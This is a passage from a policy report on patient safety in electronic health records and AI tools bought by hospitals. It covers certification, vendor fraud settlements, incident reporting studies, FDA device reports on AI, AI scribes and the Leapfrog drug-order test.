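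In 2016 Congress tried to extend the checks by requiring vendors to test their software in real settings to keep a certificate. The vendor wrote the plan, chose the customers and reported the results. The tests mostly checked whether systems could exchange records, Congress's main worry at the time, so a vendor could complete them without learning whether its dose warnings reached the doctor at a given hospital. Co and colleagues judge that these checks on installed software "were never effective".

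The testing requirements for vendors are now shrinking. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* reports that ONC had already told vendors it did not expect them to submit test plans. In December 2025 ASTP/ONC went further, proposing in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to scrap the plans and reduce the reporting of results. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version of October 2026 as much less sweeping overall than the proposal.

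The certificate was still useful to a small buyer because it meant that the product could do certain things under test, which a hospital with one IT manager could hardly have established alone. But it gave no assurance about the hospital's own installation, and the hospital had no other outside check.

### Advisers for small practices

ONC created the Regional Extension Centers in 2010 for the providers least likely to manage on their own: small primary care practices, community health centres, rural clinics, critical access hospitals and practices with many uninsured patients. It modelled them on the agricultural extension service, which has sent government advisers to farmers for more than a century. ONC made 62 awards to 60 local organisations and gave the programme more than $700 million, roughly one dollar for every forty spent on incentives. According to ONC's *Percent of REC Enrolled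 Providers in an Organization/Site and Area Type* (2016), over 80% of critical access hospitals worked with a centre.

The centres' staff helped practices choose a product, deal with the vendor, redesign their daily routines, secure patients' data and complete the paperwork for meaningful use. They often visited in person and kept in touch at least every two weeks. Some guided practices through each step, while others gave them materials to work through alone. Most centres charged nothing. In rural areas, the centres hired local people and learned which products would run on poor infrastructure.

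American Institutes for Research found that practices with this help did much better on the programme's own measures. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of an EHR, against 58% of comparable non-participants. Incentive payments for the first stage of meaningful use went to 68% of participants and 12% of the others. ONC's announcement of the results, *Regional Extension Centers* (2016), misreports the 68% as a share of the doctors who received payments.

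The whole difference cannot be attributed to the centres, because practices were not assigned to them at random. The evaluators compared participants with doctors in similar practices and counties, but did not learn why the others had not joined. Some may have had no interest in computers, whereas doctors who sign up for help with buying an EHR are usually already inclined to buy one. Others may have needed no help because they already had an EHR, which would make the comparison understate the centres' effect. An earlier review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found participants more than twice as likely as other Medicare providers to receive a payment. That is a much smaller advantage than 68% against 12%, which suggests that the size of the measured effect depends heavily on who is in the comparison group.

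These results linked professional help for small practices with faster adoption. Gulamali and colleagues go further, concluding that the help was essential and that AI will need the same. ONC paid each centre up to $5,000 for every clinician who passed three milestones: enrolling, adopting an EHR and achieving the first stage of meaningful use. Neither the milestones nor the evaluation covered medication errors, missed test results or badly set alerts. Similar proportions of participants and non-participants reported difficulties. Participants were less likely than non-participants to think the EHR had improved care for their patients, perhaps because the centres had brought in sceptics who felt they had no choice.

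The centres also had trouble with vendors. Their staff complained of poor products and what the evaluators call "unsavory vendor business practices", and many vendors did not respond when a centre tried to establish a formal relationship. The centres found no reliable remedy, although some individual advisers got results. The programme aimed to reach 100,000 clinicians, or about 1,600 per award. If an organisation representing that many clinicians could not get a vendor to respond, a two-doctor practice has little hope of doing so alone.

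The grants lasted four years, with possible extensions. Most centres hoped to continue by charging fees, but worried about whether practices would pay and whether the centres could keep their staff. Continued support matters more for safety than it did for adoption, because a practice adopts an EHR once, but somebody has to check its settings after each update for as long as the practice uses it.

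### The SAFER guides

The federal effort came closest to checking installed software with a set of questionnaires called the SAFER guides (Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience), which ONC first published in 2014. Each guide lists recommended practices, and a hospital's own team marks each practice as fully, partly or not in place. The nine original guides cover topics including system configuration, drug orders and alerts, patient identification, follow-up of test results and what staff should do when the system goes down. The guides are free and need no data analyst, which makes them unusually well suited to a small hospital.

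There is little evidence of how hospitals have used the guides. In 2018 Dean Sittig, who helped to write them, and colleagues reported on eight health care organisations that had assessed themselves against all 140 recommendations. Only 25 were fully in place at all eight. On average the organisations had fully adopted 82% of the recommendations about the safety of the technology itself and 67% of those about monitoring it. Hospitals in general may well do worse, because organisations that agree to take part in such a study are probably more attentive than most, and these eight rated themselves.

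Medicare then tried to make use of the guides routine. From 2022 it asked hospitals each year whether they had completed the self-assessment, and accepted either answer. Since 2024, hospitals have had to answer yes to avoid a penalty. The change probably led more hospitals to open the guides, but it made the answers useless as evidence, because a hospital can truthfully say yes after finding that half of the practices are missing. The survey question about local evaluation of AI has the same weakness.

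The guides would have helped the invented hospital most with configuration, which certification left out. The IT manager could have gone through the list with a pharmacist in a few afternoons. But finding a wrong setting helps only if someone has the time and the access rights to change it, which the guides don't provide.

### Vendors that misled the testers

Certification was supposed to spare small customers from testing the software. Between 2017 and 2023 four EHR companies settled federal cases over false certification, paid-for alerts or both. The government relied mainly on the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money it paid because of a false statement. If a vendor obtained its certificate dishonestly, every doctor who claimed an incentive for using that product unknowingly made a false claim.

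The first and largest case concerned eClinicalWorks, whose software many small practices used. To pass the test, an EHR had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete standard database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes the test required directly into its program. The government also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate record of users' actions, did not reliably record some orders for scans, sometimes failed to check for drug interactions and made it hard for customers to move their data to another vendor. The company settled without a finding of liability.

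| Company | Settlement | What the government alleged | Who brought it to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eClinicalWorks | 2017, $155 million | Typed in the 16 drug codes needed for the test; paid customers to promote the product | A technician who had worked for New York City |
| Greenway Health | 2019, $57 million | Altered the software it used in the test so that it seemed to handle standard medical terms; left a known error in a meaningful-use calculation uncorrected | Federal investigators |
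| Practice Fusion | 2020, $145 million | Took money from drug companies for alerts designed to increase prescriptions, including one for opioids; misled its certifier | Federal investigators |
| NextGen Healthcare | 2023, $31 million | Passed the test with the help of an extra program built for the purpose; rewarded customers for referrals | Two health professionals in South Carolina's prison system |

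Practice Fusion's case differs from the others because the harm came from what the software told doctors to do. The company had long given its EHR free to small practices and earned its income from other businesses, including drug companies. It admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert about managing pain. The drug company's marketing staff helped design the alert, but doctors saw it as ordinary clinical advice, and the screen didn't show who had paid for it. Testing whether the alert worked would not have exposed the problem, because it did what its sponsor wanted.

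Customers' employees started two of the four cases. Brendan Delaney, the whistleblower against eClinicalWorks, had been a software technician for a New York City health agency. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's $155M Settlement with Electronic Health Record Vendor* adds that he had managed projects to install the system at several institutions between 2010 and 2014. The NextGen whistleblowers worked for a state prison department. Both employers were big public customers. Delaney received a reward of about $30 million for information that regulators did not have.

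A two-doctor practice had almost no chance of noticing the same faults. A doctor who prescribes a common antibiotic sees its name on the screen but not the code that the software sends to the pharmacy. If the software fails to check for a drug interaction, the doctor sees no warning, just as when two drugs are safe together. To discover that fault, the practice would have had to enter pairs of drugs that it knew to be dangerous together and record which ones produced a warning. It had little reason to do this because the product was certified and, according to the whistleblower's complaint, the vendor had assured customers that the software met the requirements.

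Buyers who cannot test a product usually ask other customers about it, but those customers' advice is less reliable if the vendor pays them for promotion. The US government alleged that eClinicalWorks paid some customers to recommend its product, so a small practice that called a satisfied user could have been talking to someone with a financial interest in the sale.

The settlement with eClinicalWorks imposed duties on the vendor that certification had not. For five years the company had to pay for an outside body to review its software quality controls and report twice a year. It had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, list them all on its customer website with advice on reducing the risk, provide updated versions free and let customers move their data elsewhere at no charge. None of this required a practice to test anything. A small buyer of AI could use all of these protections,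 but eClinicalWorks customers received them only because one technician had sued.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

As with EHRs, the results of AI already depend on each hospital's settings and patients. A company that could type 16 drug codes into its program could also tune a model to a certifier's test cases if it knew them in advance. Keeping the cases secret and changing them often would make this harder, but somebody would have to pay for it.

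HITECH gave the government leverage over EHR vendors, because a vendor without a certificate could hardly sell to customers who wanted the incentive payments. Perez points out that the present administration, by contrast, gives providers no money to adopt AI, partly because Medicare's finances are under strain and partly because it prefers to let private investors lead. Perez thinks that competition will give AI more staying power than the EHR programme had. Competition rewards qualities that buyers can see, such as time saved on notes, but it does much less for qualities they cannot see. Some vendors deceived the testers even though the EHR market had more than 700 of them.

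One advantage of having no subsidy is that small buyers face no deadline and can let others go first. Few hospitals seem to be waiting, since generative AI has spread quickly without any incentive payment. In *Déjà Vu?*, Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) list this faster pace as one of three differences from the EHR years, along with a different legal setting and a workforce with less capacity to absorb new work. To avoid repeating the EHR's troubles, which included burnout and mixed effects on safety, they advise attending to staff, governance, leadership, training and the long term. A hospital with an AI committee can act on that advice, but at the invented hospital most of the work would fall to the IT manager.

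AI in hospitals has no general certificate like the one for EHRs, though the EHR scheme briefly covered part of the field. From January 2025 a certified EHR that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. These included who built and funded it, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the vendor would maintain it. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks. The requirement did not cover tools that a hospital bought separately from another company. An October 2026 ONC rule, which drops 14 of the scheme's 60 criteria and revises seven, ends both duties on 28 December.

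ONC did this because clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, and because it thought the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. It also expects cheaper certification to bring in more vendors and give providers more choice. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports a claimed saving of $1.55 billion.

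Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical blog, accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside but argues that the people who needed them were those who choose and oversee a hospital's software. A large majority of the public comments on the rule opposed the change. The essay advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at each update. That is sound advice for a large health system, but a critical access hospital has much less power to insist. The federal requirement gave it the same information as the largest customer without any negotiation. Such hospitals may not have used the information, however, since interpreting it still takes someone who knows what a good validation study looks like.

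The same essay describes what Medicare, a stronger buyer, has found out from a pilot it is running in six states. In the pilot, known as WISeR, AI companies screen doctors' requests for approval of certain treatments. Records released after a lawsuit show that in the first three months Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over late decisions, apparently wrong denials and an unfinished website. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. EHR certification never produced results like these from live use. Medicare could get them because, as a federal agency, it had the power to demand records and the staff to read them.

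The last difference is that AI products can be less stable over time. EHR vendors also issue updates, but the rules inside an EHR stay the same until somebody changes them, so a pharmacist who enters a dangerous pair of drugs on Monday can expect the same warning on Friday. An AI scribe can word the same consultation differently each time, and its vendor may replace the underlying model on its own servers without the clinic installing anything. A sepsis model's performance can drift without any update. A certificate issued before the sale would describe one version of such a product at one moment and become less useful with every change. As Nonalgorithmic notes, from the end of December developers of predictive tools will have no federal obligation to monitor how the tools perform after a hospital starts using them, and many tools built into EHRs also fall outside FDA review. If the vendor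 of the invented hospital's sepsis alert replaces the model in March, the hospital will have evidence about the version it bought but, unless the vendor volunteers more, none about the version its nurses are using.

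## What incident reports reveal about bought software

A hospital that gets no evidence from the vendor about the version it is running can still learn from the nurses and doctors who use it every day. One of them may notice that an order has vanished, or that the screen suggests twice the right dose, and write an incident report. For two decades researchers have studied such reports, and surveyed the people who might have written them, to learn how EHRs can harm patients. They have much less evidence of this kind about AI.

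### How a report is made and who reads it

Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital gives a patient a second dose of a painkiller because the screen did not show the first. She picks a category on the hospital's reporting form and describes the event in a few sentences. Her supervisor then investigates and writes a fuller account. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* focuses on the supervisors' accounts because they contain more that others could learn from, such as the contributing factors.

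The nurse might instead have reported it to the IT help desk as a computer problem. *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors* describes a children's cancer service where staff reported malfunctions to the help desk and unsafe situations to a confidential safety system. The service had to read both sets of reports to find the ten weak points of most concern in its electronic health record (EHR).

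Some hospitals pass their incident reports to a state or national body, which pools them. Somebody then has to work out which reports involve software, and that can take a lot of labour. For *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* (2021), Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues read all 1,486 reports that staff in 12 specialties at a Finnish university hospital had filed in the six months before and the six months after the hospital began replacing its electronic health record (EHR). They needed seven rounds of trial coding to agree on their categories. They judged that 82 reports from before the switch and 501 from after it concerned the EHR, but they had to set aside 74 of the 501 (15%), mostly because the reports gave too little detail.

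Few people see the pooled reports. A hospital's safety staff read their own hospital's reports, the state or national body holds the pooled collection, and researchers get what that body agrees to share. The vendor learns only what its customers pass on. The main exception is the FDA's database of reports about medical devices, which anyone can search online.

### Order entry and usability in American hospitals

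In an influential early study, *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) spent two years at one teaching hospital where doctors ordered drugs by computer. Instead of starting from incident reports, they surveyed 261 junior doctors, held five focus groups, interviewed 32 people and followed doctors and nurses as they worked. They identified 22 ways in which the software made medication errors more likely. Three-quarters of the junior doctors had seen each of them, which the researchers took to mean that each happened at least weekly.

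Several of their examples involved the product itself. The software spread a patient's drugs over several displays, so doctors could not see them together, and its rigid ordering formats produced wrong orders. Other problems came from the way the hospital had fitted the software into its work. Staff put reminders to renew antibiotics on paper charts, but doctors now ordered by computer and ignored them. Doctors also mistook the pharmacy's stock list for advice on doses. The doctors could see these problems, but the researchers learned about them only by asking and watching.

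In American Medical News (2005), supporters of the technology objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital studied no longer used it. AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the research, also cautioned against generalising from one hospital and one product. These are good reasons not to treat "weekly" as a national figure. But doctors using much newer systems still describe the same kinds of error, including scattered drug lists and duplicate orders.

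*Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (Howe, Adams and colleagues, 2018) covers a far larger set of reports, 1.735 million from 2013 to 2016. Most came from Pennsylvania's state patient safety authority and the rest from a nearby health system. According to WBUR's *Design Flaws In Electronic Health Records Can Harm Patients, Study Finds* (2018), the researchers first kept the 1,956 reports that named a product from one of the five largest EHR vendors in connection with harm. Of these, 557 explicitly linked possible harm to usability, meaning how easily staff can find, enter and understand information. Eighty of the 557 described temporary harm, seven possible permanent harm and two possible deaths.

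MedStar Health's *MedStar Research Team Links Electronic Health Record (EHR) Usability Issues* (2018) describes a doctor's order for a blood thinner to start on 1 October, which the software moved to 2 October. In another case, no warning appeared for a drug allergy that was in the patient's record. Either fault could come from the vendor's design or from a setting the hospital had chosen, and a few sentences written after a busy shift rarely show which. According to *The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality* (Li, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), 102 of the 557 reports involved problems with the exchange of data between systems, to which two vendors and the hospital may all have contributed. The staff saw a late dose or a missing warning, and only the researchers, who had reports from hundreds of sites, could see that such faults recurred.

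Raj Ratwani, the senior researcher on that study, led a similar one on children. According to MedStar Health's *Additional safety measures recommended after study finds EHR usability issues pose risk* (2018), his team read 9,000 reports from three health systems that probably involved both an EHR and a medication. *Electronic Health Records in Specialized Pediatric Palliative Care* states that 3,243 of the reports, or 36%, described a medication error linked to usability, and that 609 of those may have involved harm. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2019), a research foundation that worked with the hospitals, counts 396 wrong doses among the 609. Because the team chose reports in which an EHR was probably involved, the 36% does not measure the share of all children's medication errors that EHRs cause.

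The Pew Charitable Trusts also published 12 of the cases. It attributes each to a combination of design, customisation and working habits at one site, but four of the descriptions are detailed enough to suggest where the main fault lay.

| What happened | Where the main fault probably lay | What staff could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doctor's note said to withhold a blood pressure drug if the child's pressure was low. It sat in a field meant for the pharmacy, and the nurse gave the drug | Product, or the hospital's choice of screens | The doctor saw a finished note, and the nurse saw none |
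| A clinician entered a child's weight in pounds where the EHR expected kilograms, and the child got twice the right dose | Configuration, with no check on unlikely weights | An ordinary-looking number |
| The EHR treated an antibiotic as if a dispensing machine on the ward held it, so the pharmacy never prepared it | Link between the EHR and the machine | Nothing for two hours |
| Cancer doctors used both the EHR and a paper chart. The chart lacked one dose, so the child got it twice | Local workflow | The error, if they opened both records |

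A small hospital could have fixed the last of these itself by choosing one record. It would probably have needed help from the vendor, or from someone who understood how the two systems exchanged data, to correct the antibiotic error.

### What Swiss doctors did not report

Studies of incident reports miss incidents that nobody wrote up. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, came closer to counting these by asking doctors directly. In December 2024 they invited 20,245 members of a Swiss doctors' association to take a survey, and 1,933 completed it. Of these, 398 recalled an incident in the previous four weeks in which they thought using their electronic health record had put a patient at risk. The paper gives the share as 23.9%, but 398 is 20.6% of 1,933, so the higher figure may exclude doctors who skipped the question.

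Half of the 398 had reported the problem to neither the incident system nor the IT department, and 17.6% had told nobody. Whether they reported it depended heavily on the type of problem.

| Type of problem | Share of incidents | Reported to the incident system or IT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering, warnings and checks | 25% | 45% |
| Screen design and usability | 22% | 30% |
| Opening or treating the wrong patient's record | 17% | 37% |
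| Crashes and slow running | 16% | 71% |
| Access and security | 3% | 70% |

Doctors mostly report crashes, which are obviously the computer's fault. They are much less likely to report a confusing screen, perhaps because the error that follows feels like their own. An official database will therefore under-represent design faults relative to crashes, even though vendors most need to hear about design faults. An AI scribe that leaves a symptom out of a note is more like a confusing screen than a crash, so doctors may under-report that too.

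The causes were mixed here too. One doctor prescribed for the wrong patient because the software did not close old windows, which is a matter of product design. At another hospital, nobody had entered the in-house 400 mg ibuprofen dose in the system, so the software changed the order to 800 mg. That was a configuration error the hospital could have corrected. Elsewhere, intensive care staff had to type in records that the emergency department had printed out, because nobody had linked the two departments' systems.

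The survey also let the researchers compare products, which no single hospital could have done. Patient mix-ups made up 23% of the incidents described by users of Phoenix, a Swiss system, and 5% of those described by Epic users. Usability problems made up 13% for Phoenix and 30% for Epic. Schwappach and colleagues advise caution because memory and local habits affect what doctors mention, but a buyer choosing between the two would still want to know about these differences.

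Fewer than one in ten of the invited doctors replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply, so the 20% probably overstates how common such incidents are. The researchers could not check any of the accounts. Response bias is less likely to explain the finding about silence, because doctors who care enough to answer a survey are presumably more likely than others to file reports. One respondent wrote that at their hospital "a culture of silence prevents any criticism of the EMR". Others had reported problems and received no answer.

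### The queue that nobody was watching

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, is one of the largest buyers of health software in the world. In October 2020, its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the department to switch to an electronic health record (EHR) from Cerner, now part of Oracle. The department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), later investigated one fault in detail and published its findings in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022).

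A doctor ordering a scan or a follow-up visit had to pick a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver the order only if somebody had matched that location to that type of order, but the list also included locations that nobody had matched. If the doctor chose one of those, the software accepted the order without a warning and sent it to a holding area called the unknown queue instead of the clinic that should have acted on it. Between October 2020 and June 2021, more than 11,000 orders went to this queue, 77% of them for radiology.

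Four days after the switch, a radiology technician filed a support ticket because patients were asking about scans that nobody had booked. The next day the vendor's service desk searched for similar cases and found more than 2,000. Until March 2022, the hospital's staff could not list the lost orders themselves. A Cerner employee sent them a daily report, and they cancelled and re-entered the orders one by one.

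VA clinicians then reviewed the records of patients who might have been harmed. They made 1,286 assessments and classified 149 cases as harm, two of them major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled it, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalised.

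Product, configuration and daily use all played a part, and the parties disagreed about how much. The product accepted orders it could not deliver. The vendor was responsible for matching locations to orders. The VA's deputy secretary blamed human error, such as data-entry mistakes, and objected that many of the radiology orders had not really gone unfilled. The inspectors rejected both points. They noted that the old system had warned doctors about an invalid order and prevented them from signing it. This supports the inspectors' view, since the same doctors had worked safely with software that caught the mistake.

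The vendor, Cerner, could see the queue all along. Its managers told the inspectors that every customer had one, and customers had been discussing it on a Cerner help forum since 2014. Cerner later claimed in a document that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that person denied knowing about it, and the VA could not find the email that supposedly recorded the approval. The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had given the VA usable information about the queue before the switch.

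The queue also persisted after several fixes. The vendor removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. In June 2022, a VA executive said the queue held 28 orders on average, but inspectors who checked that morning found 522. By then the VA had also installed the software at other sites. VA OIG (2024) told Congress that safety and usability problems identified earlier were still present after the Columbus, Ohio, site switched in April 2022. In a separate inspection at Spokane, VA OIG described problems with reporting, tracking and resolving faults through the ticket system.

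The same fault has occurred outside the VA. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication error reports, lists orders that never reached their destination among the most frequent failures of ordering software. A 25-bed hospital could easily have the same fault, and a technician there might also notice that patients are asking about missing scans, but the hospital would not have a national patient safety team to follow up.

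### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The study by Howe and colleagues does not show how often EHR usability plays a part in incidents. Its figure of 0.03% is 557 reports out of 1.735 million, whereas a rate would be all the events divided by all the occasions on which one could have happened. The 557 reports cover only events that somebody noticed, wrote up, blamed on a named product and described clearly enough for a researcher to recognise. The 1.735 million is a count of reports, not of patients or orders. Ratwani told WBUR that he thought the published cases were the "tip of the iceberg" and declined to estimate a national total.

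The number of reports found also depends on the search. Another team, cited by Li and colleagues, found 2,625 reports involving health IT of any kind in what appears to be the same collection. The share involving harm varies too, from 19% among the usability reports in the children's study to about half in a later analysis of 1,508 medication errors linked to health IT, which *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles* cites. The researchers drew on different reports, so the higher share does not necessarily mean the software had become more dangerous.

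The Finnish hospital shows the same problem over time. EHR reports rose from 82 to 501 after the switch, but this probably overstates the increase in danger. Reports about everything else fell from 493 to 410, and the rest of the hospital is unlikely to have suddenly become safer. Staff may have spent their reporting time on the new system, or begun blaming the computer for errors they would once have described differently. Some of the increase was probably real, since the hospital was running several record systems side by side and data went missing between them.

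Few reports name the product, because the person writing is thinking about the patient. A nurse who gave a double dose files a medication error, and the form may not ask which software was on the screen. Reports that mention the ordering software may not explain its role. In the analysis of 2,522 reports, the researchers could assign a cause in only 403, or 31% of those that involved such software. A study cited by Schwappach and colleagues found just 2,627 incidents involving IT failures in ten years of national reporting in England and Wales.

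A small site is also unlikely to see enough cases to spot a rare fault. The 571 Pennsylvania facilities filed 557 reports over four years, or about one each, and small facilities would have had fewer. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 10,000 admissions. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would see about one case a decade, by which time the vendor might have replaced the product twice. A hundred such hospitals together would see ten cases a year. If staff formally reported half of them, as the Swiss doctors did, a shared database would receive five reports a year, which might be enough for an attentive reader to spot the fault.

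At Spokane, one ticket was enough because the vendor could search its own records for other orders with the same fault. The technician did not need to see a pattern. A hospital's size hardly matters if its report reaches someone who can do that kind of search.

### Reports about AI devices

The FDA's MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) holds the largest collection of reports on AI in medicine. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Clinicians and patients may report too. Each entry should give the device, the maker, the date, the type of event and a short description. The maker's comments are often included.

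| Analysis | Reports | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macquarie University | 266 over six years | 82% involved problems in getting data into the device, 11% the device itself, including its algorithm |
| *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* | 429 | 25% possibly related to AI, 34.5% too thin to judge |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 from 2010 to 2023 | 63% concerned two products, and none gave the location |
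| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 489 | All concerned 36 devices, 5% of those studied |

Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises the oldest of these analyses. Getting data into the device covers the steps before the algorithm runs, such as taking a usable image. About 16% of the reports involved harm to a patient, and human factors, meaning how people used the device, played a larger part in those than in the rest. A hospital can address human factors through training but can do little about an algorithm. The small share of reports attributed to the algorithm doesn't prove that algorithms rarely fail, because a wrong answer from a clear scan may look just like a right one, whereas a user can see that a scan is blurred.

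This problem probably explains much of the result in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). The paper reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI to see whether safety reports could support a national AI safety programme. It judged 108 to be possibly related to the AI, but another 148, more than a third of the total, contained too little information to tell. It concluded that such a programme would need a more comprehensive approach.

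Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found that none of the 943 incident reports they examined gave the place where the event happened. Nearly three-quarters did not say whether a health professional had made the report, and about a third had no date. These gaps were larger than for other medical devices. Without locations, nobody can use the reports to check whether a device fails more often in rural hospitals than in the large centres that supplied its training data.

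A lab system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 of the 943 reports and a home glucose monitor for 275. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but its own breakdown by product category does not support that, since the four largest categories account for 82%. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that the two leading products are bad, because their makers may report more diligently or sell to more people. The count includes two deaths, and in both cases the person who called the company had said that the device was not involved.

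The form allows for malfunction, injury or death, which suits a broken pump better than an algorithm that gradually gets worse. A sepsis model that misses more and more patients as the hospital's population changes has not malfunctioned on any particular day, so nurses have no event to report. The FDA's problem codes also do not separate AI from other software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that one of 27 broad categories covers both.

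*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported adverse events for about 95% of the AI devices it studied. Some of those devices may be very safe, and others may be hardly used. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists more ordinary reasons why events involving medical devices in general go unreported: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where nobody reports events.

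Comparisons over time need the same care as comparisons between devices. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a news investigation, looked at a navigation system for sinus surgery before and after its maker added AI in 2021. In about three years without AI, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. That is a small baseline, and a later rise could reflect worse performance, more operations or surgeons who had become more suspicious of the device. The reports do not include the number of operations, which would help to separate these explanations.

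### AI scribes

The invented hospital's two AI products may both be missing from the FDA's database. Many tools built into EHRs, such as sepsis alerts, fall outside FDA review, and *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) points out that many scribes also escape regulation as medical devices. No device rule then requires their vendors to report harm, and the vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety data.

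Research on AI scribes has measured errors in notes more than harm to patients. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, developed a tool to measure these errors and found some that were relevant to safety. An overview, *AI Scribes in Health Care*, reports that some evaluations found high rates of omissions and invented content, and warns that these could lead to wrong diagnoses. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study at one medical group, clinicians thought their scribe was safe as long as they reviewed every note before submitting it. They found errors infrequently, but they were checking their own notes. The study also notes that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary.

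Coiera and Fraile-Navarro consider the safety of AI scribes an urgent question that research has not answered. They point out that tired doctors make mistakes in notes they write themselves, so a count of scribe errors needs a comparison with ordinary notes. Incident reports can't supply that comparison, but they could show which errors get past the doctor's review and reach a patient, provided the clinic has kept the drafts. A study of the drafts alone can't show this.

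### A report needs somewhere to go

Reporting requires less technical skill than any of a buyer's other safety tasks. The Spokane technician did not know that the queue existed and did not need to know in order to make a report. A clinic with two doctors can write down what the software showed, what it should have shown, the time and, if the screen displays it, the version. It can also keep a screenshot or the scribe's draft. This takes a few minutes per event, and it is reasonable to expect it of every deployer, however small.

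Incident reports could improve without any extra expertise. Schwappach and colleagues suggest a reporting button inside the EHR that attaches a screenshot and technical details automatically. In the NARRATE project, supervisors dictate their investigation to an AI scribe, which drafts the report and flags important omissions. Either would help supply the detail that researchers needed but did not find in reports from the Finnish hospital and the FDA's database. A small clinic could not build such a button, so the vendor should.

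A duty to report faults does little good unless somebody receives the report and acts on it. A vendor can search its own records for the same fault, as Cerner's service desk did within a day. But it also has an interest in keeping the answer quiet, and Cerner's customers had been discussing the queue for six years before the VA learned of it. Ratwani told WBUR that hospitals may hesitate to tell vendors about problems because of liability, and some contracts have barred customers from sharing screenshots of faults. An outside body would not have these reasons to keep quiet, and could combine one report from each of a hundred clinics. Ratwani said in 2018 that a national safety centre for health IT, then under discussion, would be critically important. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest that regulators consider making incident reports mandatory for generative AI in medicine.

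Such a mandate would be easy for the hypothetical hospital to follow if it could send one form to one address and get a reply. If each vendor had its own portal, and the state, the FDA and the accreditor each wanted a different form, the IT manager would spend longer on the paperwork than on the fault. The doctors in Switzerland who wrote to their IT departments and got no reply have little reason to write again.

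## Tests of products as sold and as used

Staff file an incident report after a fault has reached them, but a test can find the fault earlier by comparing the software's output with an answer the tester already knows. Researchers have run such tests on drug-ordering software, sepsis models and AI scribes. For drug-ordering software and sepsis models, they can also compare the vendor's product with the same product in use in hospitals, and the results often differ widely.

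### Dangerous orders for invented patients

The oldest of these tests concerns drug orders. Experts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah released it in 2009. The Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals for employers and others who pay for care, now runs it, and almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) describes the procedure for testing computerised physician order entry (CPOE), or ordering on a screen. A hospital downloads between 9 and 13 invented patients, each with an age, a diagnosis, allergies and laboratory results. Staff have three hours to admit them to the live ordering system or an exact copy. The tool then releases a list of orders for these patients, many of which would harm a real person, such as a full dose of a drug for someone whose kidneys are failing. A doctor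 who regularly orders drugs enters and signs each order, writes down any warning that appears, and cancels the order before starting the next. The hospital has another three hours to finish this, copy the answers into an online form and declare them accurate. It immediately gets a score, which is the number of dangerous orders that drew the right warning divided by the number that the system allowed the doctor to place.

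No outsider watches hospitals take the test, but the rules make cheating harder. Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders, so nobody can enter the answers beforehand, as eClinicalWorks did when it typed 16 drug codes into its software to win EHR certification. Some of the orders are harmless, and a hospital that reports warnings on those gets no score. Hospitals that show fewer warnings to some doctors than to others must take the test at the setting with the fewest warnings. Hospitals must wait 120 days between attempts.

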